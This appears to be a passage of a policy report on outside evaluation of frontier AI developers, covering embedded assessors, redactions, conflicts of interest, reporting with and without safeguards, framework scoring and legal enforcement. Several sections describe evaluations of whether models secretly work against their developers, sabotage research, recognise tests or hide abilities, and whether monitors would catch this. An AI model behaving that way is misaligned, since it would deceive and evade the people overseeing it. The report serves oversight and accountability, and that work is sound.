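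METR's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't block METR from publishing, and it can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design. METR can say what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

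These terms come close to the forum's conditions, but METR's work at Anthropic shows how much redactions can still matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation that began before the embedded programme. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers about these redactions, and did so. It had the same right in its separate review of part of Anthropic's August risk report.

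In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details of what is speeding up Anthropic's research are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable argument for withholding a research method. But the redactions also mean the public has to trust METR's judgement on the most important questions, so METR's independence matters a great deal.

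### Four agreements at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that these efforts also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limit on access | What the public will get |
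|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports, after possible redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a separate test of its monitors is planned | One training run in the first phase | Findings, after possible redactions |
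| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models and selected tests | A report without results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | "Deep access", without a public definition | Findings as the work goes on, though it is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of several of the agreements. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons, but not because it is unfavourable.

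OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI if Apollo misunderstands an employee, but it also gives the company some control over what its employees can reveal.

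METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the training run it is assessing. OpenAI concedes that this scope is narrower than what METR proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR had said that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

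Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's staff will start in early December and stay for six weeks. OpenAI must approve each staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. They will see at least one internal-only model, the models' unedited reasoning, a large number of past transcripts, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more and will report any requests that OpenAI refuses.

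The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because one of the main reasons to put evaluators inside a company is to learn about models that outsiders can't test. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take complaints there. So the board will learn about problems that the public won't, and the protection depends on the committee's willingness to act.

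### Whether this is employee-like access

Critics quickly compared the agreements with Altman's promise. In the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can talk substantively. That rule might well keep an employee with a serious complaint quiet.

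OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and can ask OpenAI for a statement about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said they were getting "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

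The critics are right about the promise. Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access, and an employee whose employer approves each conversation is not typical. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, also doubts that the assessments are independent at all. That seems too harsh, since Transluce controls its own report and takes no fee, and Apollo can publish unfavourable findings.

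The terms are also better than those of the summer pilot. In that pilot, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. They couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors, but still says they fall short of what Altman pledged.

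The dispute intensified because OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety, who later said they feared the company was retreating from embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He called Altman's September statement an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back".

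OpenAI defended its programme in a statement to NPR, but NPR's report includes no explanation from the company for firing the three employees. Their fears about the programme don't establish why they were fired. Losing a technical contact still matters, because outsiders depend on people who know where the evidence is and are willing to help them find it.

### Who pays, and who is available

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, which critics see as an obvious conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic would prefer another arrangement. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the company said it was paying because the work was urgent, and that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

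In October, Anthropic listed independence among its own requirements and said that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess. Accenture is large enough not to need Anthropic's money, but the team doing the work may worry about losing its main client. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when they trust the technology. Under the forum's letter, evaluators can accept fees that don't depend on their findings, but they can't have other significant business with the developer.

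METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though developers have given it access and free use of their models. Transluce is taking no fee from OpenAI, which will cover computing costs and provide equipment and workspace. Outside evaluators can't easily avoid this support, because they can't run an unreleased model on their own computers. A developer that dislikes a report can still decline to invite the evaluator back, whoever paid for the work.

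Personal ties are harder to rule out. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who have questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but that doesn't address personal relationships. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company, a partial remedy that other evaluators could adopt.

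Evaluators that refuse developers' money find it harder to grow. In late 2024, Apollo Research (2024) was still looking for philanthropists who would commit at least a million dollars a year, and fundraising took up much of its leaders' time. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year each. Some of that money could go into a pooled fund run by a body that chooses the evaluators, so that a developer could not drop an evaluator for an unwelcome finding.

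Money won't produce experienced evaluators immediately. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects a team that size to spend most of its time keeping up with the company's documents. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security is much more positive and hopes the arrangement becomes standard. If the twelve companies with published policies each hosted one team of six throughout the year, they would need 72 people, or 144 with two teams each, as the forum's call for several organisations implies.

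METR is already involved in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes. If it becomes overstretched, or shares a blind spot with the people it assesses, both companies' results will be less reliable. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations. As long as qualified people are scarce, developers should reserve embedded teams for questions that only an insider can answer, such as what happened during training and how staff use unreleased models. Other testers can measure a model's hacking or biology skills from outside, if the developer gives them a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and several weeks to work with it.

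## Reporting the results

Outside testers and a company's own staff have to report their findings to people who can act on them. Those people make different decisions, and some details that would help one reader would be useless to another or dangerous to share with them.

| Reader | Decision | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Executives and board | Whether to release, restrict or stop | All the evidence, including staff objections |
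| Governments | Whether to intervene or prepare defences | Dangerous abilities, safeguards and incidents, in confidence where necessary |
| Other developers | Whether their own models have the same problem | New attack methods, unexpected abilities, faults in shared tests |
| Outside researchers | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence | Methods, raw counts and sample transcripts |
| Public and customers | Whether to trust the company and use the model | The conclusion, the main reasons for it and what remains uncertain |

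Companies can easily neglect the first group, because its members seem to have access to everything already. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, staff experts draft a Risk Report and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, receive the draft and the criticism, then make the decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, normally see both afterward. But they must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on arguing that other companies' models make the risk unavoidable.

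### What makes a conclusion checkable

Meta reported that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" from Llama 3.1. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes that statement as Meta's whole public account of its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks. Readers can't tell from it whether Meta tested a version that refused dangerous requests. This matters for Llama 3.1 because anyone can download the weights and train the refusals away.

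To check a claim like Meta's, a reader needs to know:

- version: which checkpoint the company tested, and how often it refused
- effort: what tools, token limits and further training the testers used, and whether the score was still rising
- runs: how many attempts or participants there were, with the successes and failures
- comparison: how well people do without the model
- threshold: what result would have changed the decision, and when the company chose it
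- reasoning: how the company got from the scores to its conclusion, including any results that point the other way
- gaps: what the testers could not test, and why

The biology trial with 153 novices shows why publishing counts is useful. Its organisers could truthfully have reported only that they detected no uplift. Because they published the counts, readers can work out that the trial was too small to rule out a doubling.

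OpenAI's published case for classifying Astra as Critical in cybersecurity passes some of these checks. A reader can compare the evidence with OpenAI's definition and with the results for the previous model, but can't tell how much of the work the experts did. Customers can't easily repeat the tests, because a released model's safeguards are supposed to stop it from carrying out attacks.

These gaps are tolerable because OpenAI concluded that the model was dangerous. They would be much more serious in a report that placed a model below Critical, because readers would need to know how hard the experts had tried.

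### The four main documents

Developers report on their models in several overlapping documents. The table compares the system card, Anthropic's Risk Report, the Model Report under the EU Code of Practice and the transparency report under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53).

| Document | When it is due | Main contents | Readers | What the developer may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | At release, by custom | Usually test results and safeguards for one model | Public | Largely the company's choice |
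| Risk Report | Every three to six months | Threat models, test results, safeguards, overall risk, and why the benefits justify it | Public, with fuller versions for staff and some reviewers | Material that is legally restricted, commercially sensitive, dangerous or private, among other grounds |
| EU Model Report | By the time the model reaches the EU market | Test methods and results, sample outputs, safeguards, reasons for proceeding | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | From the AI Office, only what national security law requires |
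| SB 53 transparency report | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | Intended uses and restrictions; for large developers, summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role | Public | Trade secrets and material that affects security, public safety or legal duties, with a justification |

SB 53 lets a developer include the required information in its system card. The law requires only summaries of the risk assessments and their results, so a developer could probably comply without stating how many evaluation runs it did or how it drew out the model's abilities.

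The EU Code comes much closer to the list above. It calls for signatories to explain how testers elicited and scored the model and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human performance. Signatories also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a model cheated in 10% of its runs, five random samples would include an example of cheating only 41% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, but outside researchers see only what the developer chooses to publish or has to include in a summary.

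In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund consider the Risk Report an improvement on the system card because it assesses the company's overall risk and explains its decisions to continue. Each report must also cover safeguards that have changed and internal models the company has begun using since the previous report.

A later report can include failures discovered after a model's release-day system card was written. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, describes how Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised its past assessment of known chemical and biological weapons for the worse.

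The report is also 186 pages long, so readers can miss its weak points. In its limitations section, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and may recognise tests more often. Such admissions help only if they affect the conclusions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic repeatedly concedes versions of his objections without changing its conclusions. He also finds it odd that cyberattack is not among the main threat models.

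Williams and Freund's main reservation is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Version 3.4 requires outside review only if a report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. Anthropic's executives, board or Trust decide whether a report is significantly redacted.

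The first condition for compulsory review is that a *model* crosses the threshold. Anthropic told investors in November that the company itself had met the threshold, but it had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not, so it could argue that the announcement did not trigger a review. The Trust can ask for a review at any time, but according to thezvi it had not done so for the August report. It would be simpler to require outside review of every significantly redacted report, whatever the model can do.

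### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen and colleagues argued in March 2025 that companies should publish results for both a version of the model without safeguards and the version customers get. They reasoned from the four possible combinations of results.

| | Released version reliably refuses | Released version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found without safeguards | Probably safe to offer as a service or to publish the weights | May be safe to release, but the company needs better safeguards before its next model |
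| Dangerous ability found without safeguards | May be safe as a restricted service; the weights must stay private | Not safe to deploy until the safeguards improve |

Results from testing a model only with its safeguards, or only without them, can mislead. If a model refuses every dangerous request, the test doesn't show whether it could have helped, which matters if someone steals the model or finds a jailbreak. A test without safeguards reveals the ability, but doesn't show whether the company could still offer the model safely through its own service. Bowen and colleagues see a reason to test refusals even in a harmless model, because the company will probably use similar safeguards on a more dangerous successor.

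Both sets of results are also only lower bounds on the danger, so even the safest combination in the table is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

In their survey of company practice, Bowen and colleagues found that few developers reported both sets:

- OpenAI came closest, with detailed comparisons for its o1 model
- Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 for weapons-related abilities, but did not say how often they refused, and did not report results with safeguards
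- Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards, and said that refusals had increased without giving a rate
- Meta described some cybersecurity tests as being "without guardrails", although the models still refused some requests
- DeepSeek and Alibaba reported neither kind of test in detail

Google's omission was especially hard to defend because, at the time, the company let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restricting the training data, so they could easily remove the safeguards Google had tested.

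Outside evaluators also mostly tested models with safeguards in place, perhaps because companies gave them no other versions. That has since changed somewhat, and Anthropic now has rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards.

The leading companies have also moved towards reporting both. For gpt-oss, OpenAI published results for the model as it would be released and for versions it had trained to comply with dangerous requests. Anthropic's policy now requires each Risk Report to cover what its models can do, how effective the safeguards are and what risk remains. The final EU Code calls for signatories to compare a model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when its abilities are fully elicited.

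The change is far from universal. As of December 2025, xAI's numerical limit for biology and chemistry still tested only the model's safeguards.

One objection is that publishing the results of tests run without safeguards tells criminals which models are worth attacking. Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies should at least report publicly whether a model passed each threshold, and give the detailed methods and results to government institutes when publication would be unsafe. This seems a reasonable compromise, because a skilled attacker can often learn that a model is good at hacking just by using it, while the public has no safe way to find out what it would do without its safeguards.

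### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments in 2026. In more than one case it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk but disputed part of the argument, so readers of these reviews need to check what METR said about the argument as well as whether it agreed with the conclusion.

The first, in March, covered a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of people who relied on it. METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had hidden from the public, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. Anthropic revised the report during this period, and METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions and explained how they differed.

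METR's May review of the February Risk Report was more critical. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

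One missing answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 20 researchers whether a model could do a colleague's job, and 19 say no and one doesn't reply. If the company counts the missing answer as a "no", a reader could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 14% of such researchers would say yes. If it would have been a "yes", the limit rises to about 22%. Even a perfect count would measure only what the researchers believe, and METR's research has shown that people often answer such questions badly.

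METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the important possibility that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before fully automating it. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

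That second kind of evidence works only for a model the public has used for a while, so it can't provide reassurance about a model that only Anthropic's staff can use. Automated research is most likely to begin with such a model. METR recommended larger surveys with more precise answers, and more use of evidence that would give early warning.

METR worked under two quite different arrangements for the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a fairly light review based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept its conclusions.

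About two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used much more evidence, including extensive data from outside the report. METR again accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, though it thought the models might already have crossed the automated-research threshold. The extra data let METR test Anthropic's judgement in ways that reviewing the report's text alone could not have allowed.

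Readers can't test METR's judgement in the same way. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress to the company's use of its own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might therefore reach a very different percentage from the same data. A second reviewer with the same access would help more than a longer public summary.

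### What to withhold, and how

Developers have three good reasons not to publish everything. Some details would help attackers, such as an unfixed software flaw or the exact laboratory step at which a model's advice was most useful. Published test questions can end up in training data and spoil the test for later models. Competitors could copy trade secrets, which may also increase the risk if those secrets speed up AI research.

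These reasons justify different kinds of redaction. A company can report that a model broke into a system in 7 of 10 attempts without naming the flaw it used, then name the flaw once the software's maker has fixed it. It can publish a few retired questions as examples and keep the others private. Trade secrets are more difficult because the secret can itself be the evidence, as it was in METR's study of what was speeding up Anthropic's research.

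Under its policy, Anthropic discloses every redaction in the public version of a Risk Report and aims to give a brief reason for each. The list of permitted reasons includes "confidential business information" and is open-ended, so it rules out very little. Outside review is the more important protection. Reviewers in the formal process get a nearly complete version, with only legally necessary redactions, and assess whether the public redactions are reasonable and whether any are relevant to a disagreement with Anthropic.

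METR puts a short statement about redactions near the top of its reports. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. Other evaluators could easily adopt this practice, which shows readers at once how much they must take on trust.

A company's own staff can also notice when the public version of a report is misleading. Anthropic now promises to give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted one to everyone with regular clearance. Under version 3.0 of the policy, in February, everyone with regular clearance was to get the unredacted report, according to Williams and Freund. The newer rule may protect secrets better, but it could leave fewer people able to spot an important omission.

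Sharing full versions with outsiders creates more places where information can leak. METR's *Updates* page describes two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the second, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but developers should still check a reviewer's security before sharing the most dangerous material.

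Confidential reports to governments can include details that would be unsafe to publish, and national security specialists may recognise a danger that the company missed. But the public can't use a confidential report to check whether the company's published conclusion was honest. The company should publish at least the threshold, the overall result and the number of runs, and leave the details to the confidential report.

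Developers also need a quick way to warn one another. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Sharing is particularly useful for problems that affect several companies' models, such as a jailbreak that gets past more than one set of safeguards. The company that discovers such a jailbreak should warn the others, including developers outside the Forum, before describing it in a system card.

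## Judging whether the commitment is kept

An outsider who has a company's policy and its published reports can check many of its promises without any access to its models. The check has four steps:

1. Find the version of the policy that was in force on the day of the release, and save a copy.
2. List the promises that a stranger could test, which are usually those that name an action, a date or a number.
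3. Match each promise with published evidence, and note when the company published it.
4. Record what is missing, what came late, and what the company has reworded since the previous version.

The first step can involve more than one document. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and Anthropic meets its legal duties through other documents, including a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic could break a promise in one without breaching the other, so anyone checking needs to read both.

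Many promises are hard to break because they let the company decide whether to act. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development.

If evidence is missing at the third step, the company may still have run the test without publishing it. The checker should ask the company and record its answer or its failure to reply.

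### GPT-6 Astra against OpenAI's framework

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two weeks after announcing that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. But when it classified the model as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it still linked to its April 2025 post about the framework. The April 2025 version is therefore the one to use in judging whether OpenAI kept its commitment.

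| Promise in the 2025 framework | Published evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the scope of testing, the results in each tracked category and the reasons for release | *Path to Astra* gives the evidence on cybersecurity, two days before release | Kept for cybersecurity; look in the system card for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement |
| Describe the safeguards on any model above the High level | *Path to Astra* has sections on resisting abuse, alignment and monitoring | Kept, though the framework has no measure of how good the safeguards must be |
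| At the Critical level, halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI paused some work on 7 August, and announced the classification and the safeguards on 1 September | Unclear |
| Bring in outside evaluators if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it | Any evidence would fit | Not testable |

The third promise is the strongest, and it is unclear from the public record whether OpenAI kept it. OpenAI acted more than three weeks before it confirmed that Astra was Critical, which was more cautious than the wording required, but it paused only the work that fell short of its stricter controls. Whether that amounts to halting development depends on when Astra counted as Critical and when OpenAI settled on the safeguards for that level.

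Someone inside the company could ask for the dated records of those decisions. None of the pilots in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is designed to answer that question.

The fourth step reveals two more changes that a checker who read only the current version would miss. In its first framework, OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its test results. The 2025 version leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post, calls this weaker but more honest, because OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise. The post says OpenAI also ignored a promise to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned for misuse.

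### A model card that came six weeks late

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (another name for a system card), although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied to critics on X that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but he gave no results. The card that xAI eventually published is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release.

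xAI may well have done the tests on time. For those six weeks, though, nobody outside could tell whether the results had supported the release, and a promise to publish is of most use when customers are deciding whether to rely on a new model. Anthropic handled a smaller lapse better in 2024. It disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and explained why.

The Grok 4 case also shows why it matters which version of a framework a model is checked against. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that Grok 4 exceeded them on cyber evaluations. The final version, published in August 2025, omitted those thresholds, so checking the model against that text alone would not have revealed the problem. A draft carries less weight than an adopted policy, but xAI should still explain why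 it removed the thresholds soon after a model exceeded them.

### What scoring the policies can show

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, made the largest published attempt to grade the policies themselves. It scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), and firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider".

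Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers deliberately set a high bar and accept that a young industry will fall short of one with decades of practice. It is fairer to compare each company with what other AI companies already promise. A company that adopted the best commitment made by any of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

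The findings on testing and monitoring were very uneven.

| Criterion | Highest scores | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting what realistic attackers could get from a model | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five scored 0% |
| Stating how often to test | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | Seven scored 10% or less |
| Allowing for improvements after training | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | All lower |
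| Watching released models for new kinds of risk | Three above 10% | Nine scored 10% or less |
| Promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | None above 0% | All twelve scored 0% |

These results help identify gaps. A company that has no testing interval can adopt Naver's, and its customers can ask why it hasn't done so. The researchers also published the quotation and reasoning behind each of their 780 scores, so readers can check them.

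Small differences in the ranking mean little. If all the criteria had equal weight, raising one score from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to a company's total. Three such changes would close the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. SaferAI's researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

A more serious limitation is that the study graded only what companies wrote. A careful company with a short policy could score badly, while one that ignores its own promises could score well. xAI's 16% is based only on the text of its framework, so the missing Grok 4 card didn't affect it. Companies also get credit for having a threshold, even one set too high to catch a dangerous model.

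A reader also can't tell from a policy whether anyone is left to carry it out. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains, and its published framework is compatible with both accounts.

Scores also go out of date. Anthropic's perfect score for testing frequency was for version 2.2 of its policy, and in February 2026 the company dropped the fixed triggers that the score was based on.

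### Anthropic's separation of plans from recommendations

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, contains two lists. The first covers the protections Anthropic intends to provide whatever other companies do. The second, more ambitious list sets out what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would need to do at each level of capability. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and describes the goals in it as public targets it will grade itself on, not "hard commitments".

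Anthropic is candid about why it made the change. It had hoped that when a model reached one of its thresholds, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too. But the test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone, and the political climate turned against regulation. It may also be impossible for one company to provide some of the protections Anthropic had planned for the most capable models. Anthropic argues that it would have been worse to keep the old structure and define those protections so loosely that it could easily comply.

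The collective-action argument against stopping alone is that if one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the world still bears most of the risk, and the least careful companies set the pace.

The strength of this argument depends on what the other companies do next. Suppose three developers each have an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 11.5%. If the most careful one stops, the risk falls to 7.8%. That benefit disappears only if the pause makes the other two more dangerous, for example because they no longer have a careful competitor to match. If their risk rose to 6% each, the total would be back to about 11.6%. Anthropic therefore needs evidence that its presence at the frontier makes its rivals safer. It can cite OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which adopted similar policies within months of its first one, but it can't show that they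 would abandon those policies if it paused.

Critics charge that Anthropic broke a promise. Semafor reported in February that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute counts Anthropic among the companies that weakened or withdrew such pledges. The pledge was meant to bind the company when pausing would hurt its business, and competition is the most predictable reason that it would.

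In Anthropic's defence, it always described the policy as open to revision, and it announced the change publicly before reaching the highest levels. The older policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had created the same danger without equivalent protection. So the promise was never unconditional, but anyone who relied on the headline commitment to pause has reason to feel misled.

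The collective-action argument also doesn't cover everything Anthropic changed. One company may be unable to defend its models against the most capable states, but it can test them on a fixed schedule whatever its rivals do. For each weakened promise, a checker should ask whether a competitor could have made it impossible to keep.

### OpenAI's exception and its unfinished rewrite

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Even then, it promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and to share information that supports this claim.

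The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model do little good if criminals can get the same help from another. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the clause because it would require OpenAI to admit publicly that it was lowering its standards, but doubts that the company would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

This exception can let the least careful company set the standard for everyone. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. A third company with a similar clause could then lower its safeguards too. Such an exception needs a fixed minimum level of protection as well as a comparison with rivals.

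eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI announced a replacement for its 2025 framework, saying that its original framework, largely written in December 2023, no longer suited models that could hack on their own. The replacement seems not to have appeared by the end of November.

OpenAI has announced new rules in blog posts. Under one, it stops a process that sets off a security alert unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 18 November, OpenAI added that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It said that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions.

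Some of the rules a company describes in blog posts are stricter than anything in its framework, but the company can drop them without amending the framework. A checker should list these rules separately and see whether the next version of the framework includes them.

### What gives a promise legal force

Until recently, a company that broke its safety policy risked little more than bad publicity. Several governments have now added penalties.

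| Measure | Date | What it does | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Large developers must publish a framework and comply with it | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
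| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Large developers must publish a framework and report safety incidents | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Six companies agree to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty equals about 26 minutes of revenue, while a penalty of 3% of turnover is $600 million, or 11 days' revenue.

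SB 53 is unusual because it makes a company's own promises binding. Large developers can't make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their framework. If they materially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The justification helps outside checkers, who would otherwise have to compare the two versions and guess the reason for each change.

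California has also been preparing to enforce its AI laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans in November 2025 to hire an AI expert and investigative technologists, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

But it is still unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53, and the law gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to testing every three months can be fined for testing after four, while a violation is much harder to prove if the developer commits only to testing "as appropriate." A company's lawyers may therefore advise against the precise commitments that the scoring study recommends.

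Audits could help by giving auditors access to the records behind a company's public statements. California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The White House Accord also provides for an outside auditor, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The FRONTIER Act is a bill that has not become law.

### California's case against OpenAI

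On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, both older and broader than SB 53.

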